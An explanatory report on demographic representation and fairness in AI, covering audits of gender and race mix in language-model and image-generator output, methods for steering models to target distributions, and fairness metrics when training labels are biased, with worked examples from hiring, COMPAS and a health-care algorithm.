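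Neither experiment measured the effect of seeing such pictures for years. Kay and colleagues appeal to cultivation theory, which comes from television research and holds that repeated exposure gradually shapes how people see the world. The longest follow-up came three days later, when Guilbeault and colleagues tested how quickly people linked men with science and women with the liberal arts. Only the people who had searched for images still differed from the control group. Researchers dispute the reliability of this kind of test, and Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive.

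Later work broadly supports an effect. The Institute for Public Relations summarises three studies by Vlasceanu and Amodio, with 130, 137 and 128 participants, that used invented search results for little-known professions. People who saw a more balanced set were more likely to think that women did the job. We would expect pictures to matter most for unfamiliar jobs, because in the equation above a person's earlier opinion counts for far more than the pictures do. In an experiment with 459 people, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* found that searching for pictures of occupations also strengthened biased beliefs about women's and men's ages and affected whom participants preferred to hire.

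However, in Wang and colleagues' experiments on mistaken search results, a single page of stereotyped errors had no measurable effect on beliefs. *Perceptions in Pixels* also points out that research on image search has mostly used queries that researchers picked by hand, often occupation names, so it covers a narrow part of what people look for.

Even a large effect on beliefs would not by itself favour equal shares. Participants in the study by Kay and colleagues already had a good idea of the workforce before seeing any pictures, and their estimates accounted for about 72% of the variation in the real figures. If pictures pull beliefs towards what they show, equal shares would make people's estimates less accurate, whereas real-world statistics would make them more accurate. A developer might still prefer equal shares, in the belief that a girl who overestimates the number of female engineers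 may be more willing to become one. That would mean accepting some inaccuracy in return for wider ambitions, but the experiments did not test whether such overestimates have this effect.

### Letting the user declare the target

Since people disagree about the target for good reasons, one response is to let each user set it. Nizam and Davis built a system that does this without changing the image generator. It works in five steps:

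1. The user chooses a target, such as equal shares, US statistics, global statistics or percentages of their own.
2. If the target depends on statistics, a language model (GPT-4o) looks for them and returns the groups, their shares, its sources and a confidence score. For one request for a doctor, it returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% Other, with a confidence of 0.82.
3. If confidence is too low, as for "a smiling person", the system falls back on equal shares of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised.
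4. The system writes a separate prompt for each group ("a doctor who is Asian") and divides the pictures among the prompts according to the target.
5. It stores the target, sources and prompts in a log. Another program then measures skin tone in the finished pictures.

In ten high-status occupations, one version of Stable Diffusion gave fewer than 2% of people dark skin. With a target of equal shares for light, medium and dark skin, this rose to 30%. The distance from the target is Σ(p − q)², summed over the three groups, where p is a group's share of the pictures and q is its share of the target. It fell from 0.179 to 0.023. Across four image generators, the average reduction in distance ranged from 69% to 91%.

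Other ways of adjusting prompts can miss their target badly. EntiGen, an earlier method that uses fixed wording, gave 78% of the people in high-status jobs dark skin when the target was a third. Nizam and Davis explain that captions for these jobs often mention dark skin but seldom light skin, so asking for dark skin has a strong effect and asking for light skin has hardly any. A developer who intends equal shares may therefore get quite different ones, and would have to measure the output to find out.

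The fourth step divides the pictures among groups in a way that works well for the batches of 50 in the experiments, but not for small requests. The system multiplies each group's share by the number of pictures and rounds the result. For one picture of a doctor, the White share of 55.2% rounds to one and every other share rounds to zero, so everyone who asked for one picture would get a White doctor. A request for four pictures would give two White doctors, one Asian, one Other and no Black doctors. Choosing the group at random for each picture, with the target shares as probabilities, would bring the mix across many users close to the target.

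The system also doesn't check whether its pictures match a target based on labour statistics, although the log records what it requested. These statistics use racial categories, while the system measures skin tone, because nobody can reliably read a person's race from a picture. Nizam and Davis therefore calculate the distance only for targets set in terms of skin tone.

Nizam and Davis do not claim to know the correct target, and say their contribution is to make the choice visible. That helps to settle who is responsible when a user enters percentages. If an advertiser asks for only white families, the log will record the request. The system would comply, since its formula allows one group to make up 100% of the pictures, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that people could use it to exclude others. A deployer who offers this control has to decide which targets to refuse, and is responsible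 for that decision.

Most users will probably never set a target. In the experiments, the system used global statistics unless told otherwise, GPT-4o chose the list of groups, and the researchers set the fallback. A user who accepts these settings may not know that any choices were made. The deployer is still responsible for those choices, just as if users could not change the settings.

The experiments measured the beliefs of viewers, who usually don't write the prompt. Someone reading a careers brochure sees the pictures but not the log, and can't tell whether half of the engineers are women because that reflects the profession as it is or as the publisher wants it to be. The publisher could tell them with a one-line note, such as "The people in these pictures follow equal shares, not workforce statistics."

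## What mix of people current models produce

When neither the developer nor the user sets a target, the mix of people in a model's output depends on its training and the wording of the prompt. Since 2025, researchers have measured this mix by asking models to invent people in various jobs and counting the women and men. All the models they tested came out in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. The output rarely matches workforce statistics or an equal split. Many language models write a higher share of women than the workforce has, but still give them stereotypical jobs.

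### More women in the same order

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2, to write the opening of a story about a person with a given occupation. They didn't mention gender in the prompt, but they asked for the main character's full name and used a program to infer the character's gender from it. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations.

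Women typically made up between 65% and more than 80% of a model's characters. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Averaged across occupations, women's share was 14 to 29 percentage points higher than in US labour statistics, depending on the model.

The researchers then ranked the occupations from most male to most female and compared each model's ranking with one from the labour statistics and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means perfect agreement. The models' tau ranged from 0.46 to 0.74 against the human ratings and from 0.34 to 0.66 against the labour statistics. At 0.74, a model and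 the human raters order about 87% of pairs the same way.

All ten models' rankings matched the ratings more closely than the statistics, and Chen and colleagues conclude that models reflect people's perceptions more than the actual workforce. But the differences in tau are small (0.03 to 0.12), and the ratings, which are about 20 years older than the statistics, may partly describe an earlier workforce. The evidence is clearer that the models' rankings resemble those from both the ratings and the statistics, even though the models write far more women.

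### Shifting an average and removing a pattern

An invented example shows how a model can write more women and keep its stereotypes. A language model first learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. Post-training is the further training that turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Suppose that a base model's characters match the workforce, and that post-training triples the odds that a character is a woman. (The odds are the number of women for every man.)

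1. In the base model, 90% of nurses, 50% of accountants and 10% of mechanics are women, so the odds are 9, 1 and 1/9.
2. Tripling the odds gives 27, 3 and 1/3.
3. Converting these back to percentages gives 96%, 75% and 25%.

| Model | Nurses | Accountants | Mechanics | Average | Gap between nurses and mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 80 points |
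| After tripling the odds | 96% | 75% | 25% | 65% | 71 points |
| Same average, no pattern | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 points |

After post-training, women's share exceeds the workforce figure in every occupation and averages more than half. Yet a mechanic is still three times as likely to be a man as a woman. The occupations rank in the same order by women's share, and the odds of being a woman are still 81 times as high for a nurse as for a mechanic. The percentage-point gap between the two occupations shrinks only because nurses were already close to 100% women, but subtracting the new gap from the old one would give a 9-point reduction in measured bias.

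The average of 65% alone doesn't distinguish the second model from the third. To remove the pattern, a developer would have to change the gender mix by different amounts in different occupations, and in this case make fewer of the nurses women.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in OLMo 3. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed this model, publishes a copy from each stage of training, so researchers can see when its behaviour changes. Gadhia and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter version write 9,600 short narratives about people in 15 occupations, without stating anyone's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the person was a woman were:

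- 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers
- 2.77 times as high after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers
- 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

If the base model made a character a woman half the time, an odds ratio of 3.14 would raise that to 76%. Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. The later increases are uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.14 to 4.62 at the end). The base model can't follow instructions, so it needed a differently worded prompt, which may account for part of the first increase.

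Occupation made a much larger difference than any stage of training. The odds of being a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. However, the statistical model behind these figures gives each training stage a single odds ratio for all occupations, so it assumes that post-training doesn't change the differences between occupations and can't be used to test this. The separate rates for each occupation are better evidence, and they show that the male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to go to women.

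Chen and colleagues had already suspected that post-training was the cause, because GPT-2 XL, which predates most post-training methods, made 82% of its protagonists male. But GPT-2 XL is also older and smaller than the models they compared it with. Following one model through its training stages is a better test, and it complicates the explanation. Before any post-training, OLMo 3 wrote a higher share of women than the US workforce has in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues checked.

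The examples used for supervised fine-tuning don't explain the shift toward women in the 15 occupations either. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men in these examples, and most mentions of the occupations referred to men.

### One gender for each occupation

In the invented example, a quarter of the post-trained model's mechanics are women. Real models can produce much less variety. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues collected more than 1.5 million profiles of US workers in 41 occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium. The profiles had fields for gender and ethnicity.

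In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender. The more common gender accounted for 99% of GPT-4's workers and 89% of Gemini's. Kendall's tau would not reveal this, because it uses only the order of the occupations. Three occupations with 51%, 50% and 49% women would have the same ranking as three with 100%, 50% and 0%.

The single gender was usually the more common one in the real occupation, so these models often behaved like the majority classifier that predicts painting for every woman. But in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the generated workers had the gender that is less common in the real occupation, and in 20 of these cases the models made women the majority. Women are 23% of US chefs but between 59% and 100% of the models' chefs, and Gemini made 78% of engineers women, compared with 15% in reality. A company that tests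 a product on invented customers or workers would therefore see little of the variety in any real occupation.

The results for race were more extreme. On average, the share of White workers was about 31 percentage points below the labour statistics and the share of Black workers was 9 points below, while the Hispanic share was 17 points above and the Asian share 12 points above. Nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic, including 99.9% of Gemini's. Part of the White shortfall may come from a difference in categories, because the statistics can count one person as both White and Hispanic, whereas the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of workers. This difference can hardly explain the shortage of Black workers, who were almost absent from many occupations.

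Three of the four models usually gave women and men in the same occupation identical salaries, which removed a real pay gap. Among the occupations with published figures, men's median pay exceeds women's by a median of $7,592 a year. In these models, occupation seems to have determined salary and almost determined gender as well.

### Why the audits disagree about women

The same set of profiles can show women as over-represented or under-represented, depending on how the results are combined. Van der Linden and colleagues report that women were modestly over-represented on average. They estimated the models' output for an occupation in which 36% of workers are women. Women's estimated share was above 36% by 10.7 points for GPT-4, 9.1 for DeepSeek and 6.9 for Mistral, and below it by 7.6 points for Gemini. These four estimates average 4.8 points above 36%, but a single regression on all the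 models' output gives a share 6.1 points below it.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, compared the media that models generate with the same models' answers to a direct question. They first surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually performs 22 roles, including domestic ones such as grocery shopping. They put the same question to eight models, then asked the models for scripts and other media about a person in each role.

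When asked directly, the models described local patterns well. For the five general-purpose models, the correlation between their answers and the survey averaged 0.81. But the average role was 44% male in the models' answers and 66% male in the media they wrote. The 44% figure is approximate because it treats an answer of "most often men" as 75% male. The gap between the models' answers and the characters they wrote depended heavily on the language of the prompt.

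| Country and prompt language | Male share in the models' answers | Male share of the characters |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 51% | 84% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39% | 72% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 47% | 62% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 41% | 50% |
| United States, English | 41% | 51% |

English prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria also produced about 51% men. The "male skew" in English is therefore relative to the models' answers, and the characters are split almost evenly on average. That is still far from the surplus of women that Chen and colleagues found. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their study specified nationalities, used different roles and inferred gender differently. The models were also different, and nobody has varied all these factors one at a time.

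Here the pattern changed along with the average. The models' answers put the male share at about 17% for playing with children and 86% for being a legislator, but in the media the shares were 63% and 67%. Other differences remained, such as the one between secretaries (37% male) and farmers who sell their crops (87%).

One possible explanation is that models asked for a script imitate existing scripts. Men are about 75% of the characters in film and television, according to research that Kazemi and colleagues cite. This explanation would fit the evidence from Stable Diffusion, whose output most resembles the training pictures with captions similar to the prompt. The Swahili model UlizaLlama3 offers some further support. It learned from conversations involving mostly pregnant women and new mothers, and it was the only one of the eight models to write more women than its answers implied.

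The share of female characters also depends on the type of character. In the stories about jobs, GPT-4o wrote a higher share of women than the workforce has, but in Finkley and colleagues' study it wrote very few female animals.

Image generators have mostly overrepresented men. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, released between 2022 and 2024. About 76% of the pictures showed men. Depending on the version, women's share was on average 20 to 31 percentage points below their share in US labour statistics. For example, women are 92% of US hair stylists but only 31% of those generated by SDXL, one of the four versions. The models still reproduced some of the differences between occupations, since 97% to 100% of the programmers they generated were men, compared with 52% to 70% of the hair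 stylists.

Older language models erred in that direction too. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the original OLMo with its training text for 220 occupations. Only 28 of them appeared more often with words for women than for men. The base model followed the text closely and slightly exaggerated the shortage of women. Post-training reduced the shortage but did not remove the stereotypes.

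It is unclear why the original OLMo's base model wrote too few women and OLMo 3's base model wrote too many, because both the training data and the prompts differed. Thaler and colleagues used openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", while Gadhia and colleagues asked the model to fill in missing details and listed gender as an example.

Of these models, the original OLMo's base version comes closest to matching one of the possible targets, its own training data. The English-language characters in the study by Kazemi and colleagues approach equal shares, but only when averaged over many roles.

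### Training a model to a stated distribution

When Kazemi and colleagues asked eight models to include balanced representation or to avoid defaulting to a male protagonist, seven overshot towards women. The request for balance lowered the correlation between GPT-5.1's characters and the local survey from 0.45 to −0.22. Asking for the country's actual demographics avoided the overshoot but did not reliably bring the output closer to the survey.

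Each request is separate, so to produce 21% women, a model must choose a woman with a probability of 21% every time. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, train models to do this:

1. The developer states the target share of women and men for each occupation.
2. The method adds a steering token for each gender, a marker that the model must produce before its reply.
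3. Training adjusts the probability of each token towards the target. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p\* log(p\*/p), where p\* is a gender's target share and p is the model's probability for its token.
4. A second penalty trains the model to write a reply that matches the token.
5. In use, the model picks a token at random with the learned probabilities and then writes the reply.

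In the US, 21% of software developers are women, so the first penalty is zero if the model chooses the female token 21% of the time. The penalty is about 0.08 if the model chooses it 8% of the time, and it grows without limit as that share approaches zero.

Jiang and colleagues tested four small Qwen and Llama models on British and American occupations, with either workforce statistics or equal shares as the target. They asked each model for the gender of someone in the occupation, and separately for a story about that person's day. The table gives the average distance between women's share and the target for the American occupations, in percentage points.

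| Method | Direct question, workforce target | Direct question, equal shares | Story, workforce target | Story, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 18 | 31 | 23 | 35 |
| Stating the target in the prompt | 23 | 30 | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the target proportions | 20 | 7 | 23 | 35 |
| DPO | 19 | 50 | 24 | 33 |
| Steering tokens | 11 | 7 | 26 | 35 |

For direct questions, steering tokens came closest to the workforce target, but ordinary fine-tuning did as well as steering tokens when the target was equal shares. Stating the target in the prompt barely helped with equal shares and worsened the match to the workforce. DPO was off by 50 points on equal shares, which means it gave everyone in an occupation the same gender.

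Jiang and colleagues explain that preference training pushes a model towards a single best answer. In the standard theory of DPO, if answers with women win a share p of the comparisons, training multiplies the odds of a woman by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), where a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. With β at 0.1, a common setting, winning 60% of the comparisons multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that began with even odds would choose a woman 98% of the time. An exact tie should change nothing in theory, but a small imbalance during training can grow in the same way.

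Preference training, a common step in building chatbots, may be one reason the models in the 41-occupation audit so often settled on one gender. But the evidence is mixed, because the DPO stage changed OLMo 3's odds only slightly.

The steering method also worked on new occupations. After training on the British list, the models were within 5 to 13 points of the target on the American list. But the method made no clear difference to the gender of characters in stories. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a model's existing associations are harder to override in longer text. They leave the choice of target to whoever uses the method, since the choice depends on the application.

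For stories, as for pictures, a deployer could instead have a program pick the gender at random and write it into the prompt, but the stories could still treat women and men differently. Gadhia and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 with prompts that stated the person's gender. The base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men. After post-training, they were less varied than the stories about men, by about half a standard deviation.

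## When the labels are wrong about one group

Rejecting a qualified applicant is a mistake, unlike choosing a woman or a man as a story's main character. But an employer who trains a model on past applications has only assessors' ratings, not a record of who was qualified, so the model learns to predict who will get a good rating.

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) uses the term "construct" for the quality a decision is meant to be based on. People usually have to judge that quality by something easier to record. The paper's examples are an IQ score for intelligence and years of experience for knowledge of a job. Random errors in such substitutes have well-known remedies, but errors that fall more heavily on one group are harder to deal with. The paper cites research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions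 test, work differently for African-American students. The same score may therefore not mean the same ability.

Since nobody can observe the construct directly, a developer has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions:

- "What you see is what you get": the labels accurately reflect the construct, so a gap between groups in the labels is a real gap.
- "We're all equal": the groups are equal in the construct, whatever the labels show, so a gap in the labels is an error of measurement.

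Both are true if the labels are accurate and show no gap, and both are false if the groups differ but the labels get the size of the difference wrong. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the causes were outside the groups' control. That reading concerns real differences, while this section is about mistaken labels.

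### Two hundred unrecorded women

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 400 of each are qualified. The assessors recognise all 400 qualified men but only 200 of the qualified women, and they never rate an unqualified person as qualified. According to the labels, 40% of the men and 20% of the women are qualified.

The table compares a model that reproduces these labels exactly with a model that selects exactly the people who are qualified.

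| | Reproduces the labels | Finds the qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 40% | 40% |
| Women selected | 20% | 40% |
| Agreement with the labels | 100% | 90% |
| Group-to-task amplification | 0 | −0.10 |
| True positive rate against the labels, men and women | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| False positive rate against the labels, men and women | 0% and 0% | 0% and 25% |
| Correct about who is qualified | 90% | 100% |

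The second model disagrees with 200 of the 2,000 labels, all for qualified women whom the assessors wrongly labeled "unqualified". It selects women at a rate 20 percentage points higher than in the labels and men at the same rate as in the labels, so its amplification score is −0.10. It passes demographic parity and equal opportunity. It fails equalized odds because it selects 200 of the 800 women labeled "unqualified" but none of the men with that label.

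An employer who had only the labels would probably choose the wrong model, because it agrees with every label, satisfies equalized odds and has zero amplification. The better model would get the same absolute amplification score as one that selected no women, since both differ from the labels by 20 points for women.

Demographic parity is the only metric in the table that favours the right model, and it does so only because the same number of women and men are qualified. If the assessors had been right and only 200 women were qualified, every row calculated from the labels would stay the same, but the second model's 200 extra women would be mistakes. The labels and predictions therefore can't show which model is better.

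### Which assumption supports which metric

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, define a kind of amplification that uses the construct as its baseline. Write Y′ for the construct, so that Y′ = 1 means that someone really is qualified. A model shows disparity amplification if

|P(Ŷ = 1 | man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | woman)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | man) − P(Y′ = 1 | woman)|

Disparity amplification means that the gap between the groups is larger in the predictions than in the construct. The model that reproduces the labels shows disparity amplification because it predicts a gap of 20 points where the true gap is zero, even though its bias amplification is zero. The model that identifies the qualified people shows no disparity amplification.

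Disparity amplification usually can't be calculated, because that requires knowing the construct. Yeom and Tschantz instead use the concept to work out which ordinary metrics make sense under which assumptions. They require that every model that passes a metric be free of disparity amplification, and that a perfect model be able to pass it.

If the groups are equal, demographic parity meets both requirements. A model that passes has no gap, so its gap can't exceed the true one. A perfect model passes because equal shares of the groups are qualified. If the labels are accurate, equalized odds meets both requirements. For a model that passes, the gap in the predictions is the gap in the labels multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, as in the painting example. That difference is never more than 1, so the predictions can't have a larger gap than the labels. A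 perfect model passes because it makes no errors in either group.

Each metric fails when its assumption is false. If the labels are wrong, the model that copies the assessors' mistakes still satisfies equalized odds. If the groups truly differ, demographic parity limits accuracy, averaged over the two groups, to at most one minus half the true gap. The painting photographs have a gap of 50 points, so the limit is 75%, and any model with parity must make at least 20 mistakes in 80 pictures.

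On this account, two people who share an idea of discrimination can still want different metrics because they disagree about whether the labels are accurate. This helps explain many disputes about fairness, though not all. Disparity amplification concerns only how many people in each group a model selects, so an employer who chose the 400 qualified men and 400 unqualified women would not show it. Yeom and Tschantz accept this, and say their definition can be used to incriminate a model but not to clear it.

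Yeom and Tschantz are more critical of predictive parity, a metric long used in educational testing. A model satisfies it when the people it selects are equally likely to be labeled "qualified" whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of the people it rejects. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model can satisfy predictive parity with almost the largest possible gap between groups. The following model does so, to the nearest percentage point, on the labels in the hiring example.

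| | Selected | Selected and labelled qualified | Rejected | Rejected and labelled qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 990 | 398 (40%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Women | 10 | 4 (40%) | 990 | 196 (20%) |

The model selects 99% of men and 1% of women. Predictive parity doesn't detect this because it compares people who received the same prediction, not how many people in each group received it. Bias amplification, with a score of 0.39, and equalized odds would both detect it.

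In practice, the labels may be partly right. Yeom and Tschantz therefore propose assuming that the true gap is a fraction α of the gap in the labels, with α between 0 and 1. A model passes the corresponding test if the gap in its predictions is no more than α times the gap in the labels. The test is demographic parity when α is 0. When α is 1, it allows a gap as large as the one in the data, as does a score of zero on a bias amplification metric. If an employer thinks that half of the 20-point gap in the ratings reflects a real difference in qualifications, α is 0.5 and the model may have a gap of up to 10 points.

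Choosing the wrong α does predictable harm. If the true value is 0.5 and the employer enforces 0, the model can be right about at most 95% of applicants. If the employer enforces 1, a model with twice the true gap may pass the test. Yeom and Tschantz suggest settling the value through social research and public dialogue. Their range for α assumes that labels either match the true difference or exaggerate it. But labels can also understate a difference, as they did in the best-known audit of a health care algorithm.

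### When a fairness constraint corrects the labels

Forcing a model to satisfy a fairness metric usually makes it less accurate. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that doing so can make a model more accurate when the training labels are biased, if we measure accuracy against the true labels.

Suppose the assessors missed the 200 qualified women at random, so an application contains no clue to whether they missed that person. A model can learn to recognise qualified women but can't predict which of them the assessors labelled "qualified". It disagrees with 200 labels whether it selects all 400 qualified women or no women at all. If the assessors had missed one more qualified woman, the most accurate model by the labels would reject every woman.

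Now suppose the employer requires equal opportunity, measured on the same faulty labels. A model that rejects every woman has a true positive rate of zero for women, so it must also reject every qualified man to make the rates equal. That adds 400 disagreements, bringing the total to 600. A model that selects all the qualified women and men still has only 200 disagreements. Training therefore favours the model that finds the qualified people, and the employer doesn't need to know how many women the assessors missed.

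This works because random under-recording leaves the true positive rate about the same. The 200 women recorded as qualified are a random sample of the 400 who are qualified, so a model that finds 75% of the 400 will find about 75% of the 200. Under-recording can distort the false positive rate, though, because the missed women are counted among the people labelled unqualified.

Blum and Stangl also consider data that is missing some qualified members of a group, perhaps because they had better options elsewhere and never applied. The table gives the rates of the model that identifies exactly the qualified people, first when 200 qualified women are mislabeled and then when those women are missing from the data.

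| | 200 women mislabelled | 200 women absent |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, men and women | 40% and 40% | 40% and 25% |
| True positive rate, men and women | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| False positive rate, men and women | 0% and 25% | 0% and 0% |

Demographic parity would rule out the right model when the women are missing from the data, and equalized odds would rule it out when they are mislabeled. Equal opportunity allows it in both cases.

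The theorem covers both faults at once and allows for a best model that isn't perfect. Its quantities are

- r, the disadvantaged group's share of the population
- η, the share of people about whom even the best model is wrong
- β₊ and β₋, the shares of the group's qualified and unqualified members who remain in the data
- ν, the share of the remaining qualified members whom assessors record as unqualified

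Training with equal opportunity recovers the best model if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

If the first inequality fails, training favors a model that rejects everyone, and if the second fails, it favors one that accepts everyone. In the hiring example, r and ν are 0.5, η is 0 and nobody is absent, so the two sums are 0.5 and 1. In both sums, the (1 − r) term represents the group with accurate labels, which has to be large enough to outweigh the errors in the other group. If women were two-thirds of the applicants, the method would fail once the assessors missed more than three-quarters of the qualified ones. If the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and the best model is wrong about fewer than 25% of people, the method works with any amount of under-recording as long as some qualified members keep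 the right label.

The theorem also assumes that the best model selects the same share of each group and is wrong equally often about each, which implies equal base rates. This is the "we're all equal" assumption again. Without it, the best model may fail equal opportunity even when the labels are perfect. Suppose it selects 40% of men and 20% of women and is wrong about a random 10% of each group. Its true positive rate is then 86% for men and 69% for women, so the equal opportunity constraint rules it out.

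The requirement that assessors miss people at random may be the hardest to meet. Suppose they passed over exactly those qualified women who had taken a career break. A model can learn this pattern and agree with every label. It will then identify every woman and man the assessors recorded as qualified, so it satisfies equal opportunity perfectly. Training will produce this model, and the 200 women will be passed over again. Prejudice often follows a pattern like this, so equal opportunity is a weaker safeguard in practice than one might expect from the theorem.

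In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, and that the result still holds when the best model's errors are more common for some people than for others, up to a limit. They also extend the result to arbitrary populations if the model may decline to decide uncertain cases, or if the best model is robust to small changes in the data. These versions still assume that the best model satisfies equal opportunity on the unbiased data. If the same bias distorts the data repeatedly, and some unqualified members of the group also drop out each time, recovery eventually becomes impossible. They warn that such simple models of bias can't faithfully represent how real data become biased.

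### Arrests and offences

COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, has very unequal false positive rates but near-zero amplification, which Wang and Russakovsky attribute to its calibration. A score is calibrated within groups if, for example, 60% of the people in each group who score 60% are rearrested.

An invented example shows how a calibrated score can have zero amplification and unequal error rates at once.

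| Score | Group 1: people | Group 1: rearrested | Group 2: people | Group 2: rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 450 | 45 |
| 30% | 500 | 150 | 250 | 75 |
| 60% | 250 | 150 | 300 | 180 |
| 80% | 250 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 300 |

If a court treats scores of 60% or more as high-risk, it will label 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 high-risk. These shares equal the groups' rearrest rates, so amplification is zero. But among people who were not rearrested, the court labels 150 of 500 in group 1 (30%) high-risk, compared with 120 of 700 in group 2 (17%).

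A better formula could not completely remove this kind of imbalance. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet three conditions together only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who are rearrested, and equal average scores across groups for people who are not. In the example, people who are not rearrested have an average score of 41% in group 1 and 24% in group 2.

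Whether unequal error rates are an innocent result of different base rates depends on the labels, which record arrests, while the court wants to know about offences. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite evidence that enforcement can differ even where offending is the same. In Seattle, the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same, judging by surveys and field observation. Another study measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding still received different numbers of tickets.

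Suppose that 500 people in each of the invented groups reoffend, and that the police catch all of them in group 1 but only 300 in group 2. The true base rates are equal, but the score is calibrated to rearrests, which depend on policing as well as crime. The false positive rates are unreliable too, because 200 of the 700 people in group 2 who were not rearrested did reoffend. The defence of COMPAS based on its calibration and the criticism based on its error rates therefore both depend on the same doubtful labels.

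Extra information can make such a model worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on offending, the one who lives there has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer there to build up the same record. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model that uses the neighbourhood will predict arrests better and offences worse. The general rule is to leave out an input if, given the other inputs, it is linked to the label (here, arrest) and the construct (offending) in opposite directions.

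Even with perfect records of offending, predicting risk would differ from labeling photographs. Identical photographs show the same activity, but defendants with identical records may behave differently after their release, so there is no correct answer when a court makes its decision. Wang and Russakovsky add that risk can change. A program that treats it as fixed misses the chance to reduce it, for instance by helping a defendant instead of detaining them. The two researchers also note that one could call a model with no amplification necessarily unfair in this setting, because it perpetuates past biases.

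### How anyone could learn that the labels are wrong

To detect faulty labels, an auditor needs other evidence about what the labels are meant to measure. The Seattle researchers used surveys, and the speeding researchers used phone data. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used medical records to audit a commercial program that helps American health systems decide which patients get extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type are applied to about 200 million people a year.

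The program was supposed to identify patients with complex health needs, but its label was the amount spent on a patient's care in the following year. It did not use race as an input. The researchers had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results.

The program looked fair when judged by its label, because patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs whatever their race. At the median score, for example, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

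The medical records, however, showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the program automatically identified patients for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The program predicted cost accurately, but it underestimated Black patients' need relative to white patients' because their care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the lower cost, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, childcare and work, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system.

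The researchers used a simulation to estimate the effect on patients. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off for automatic identification with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

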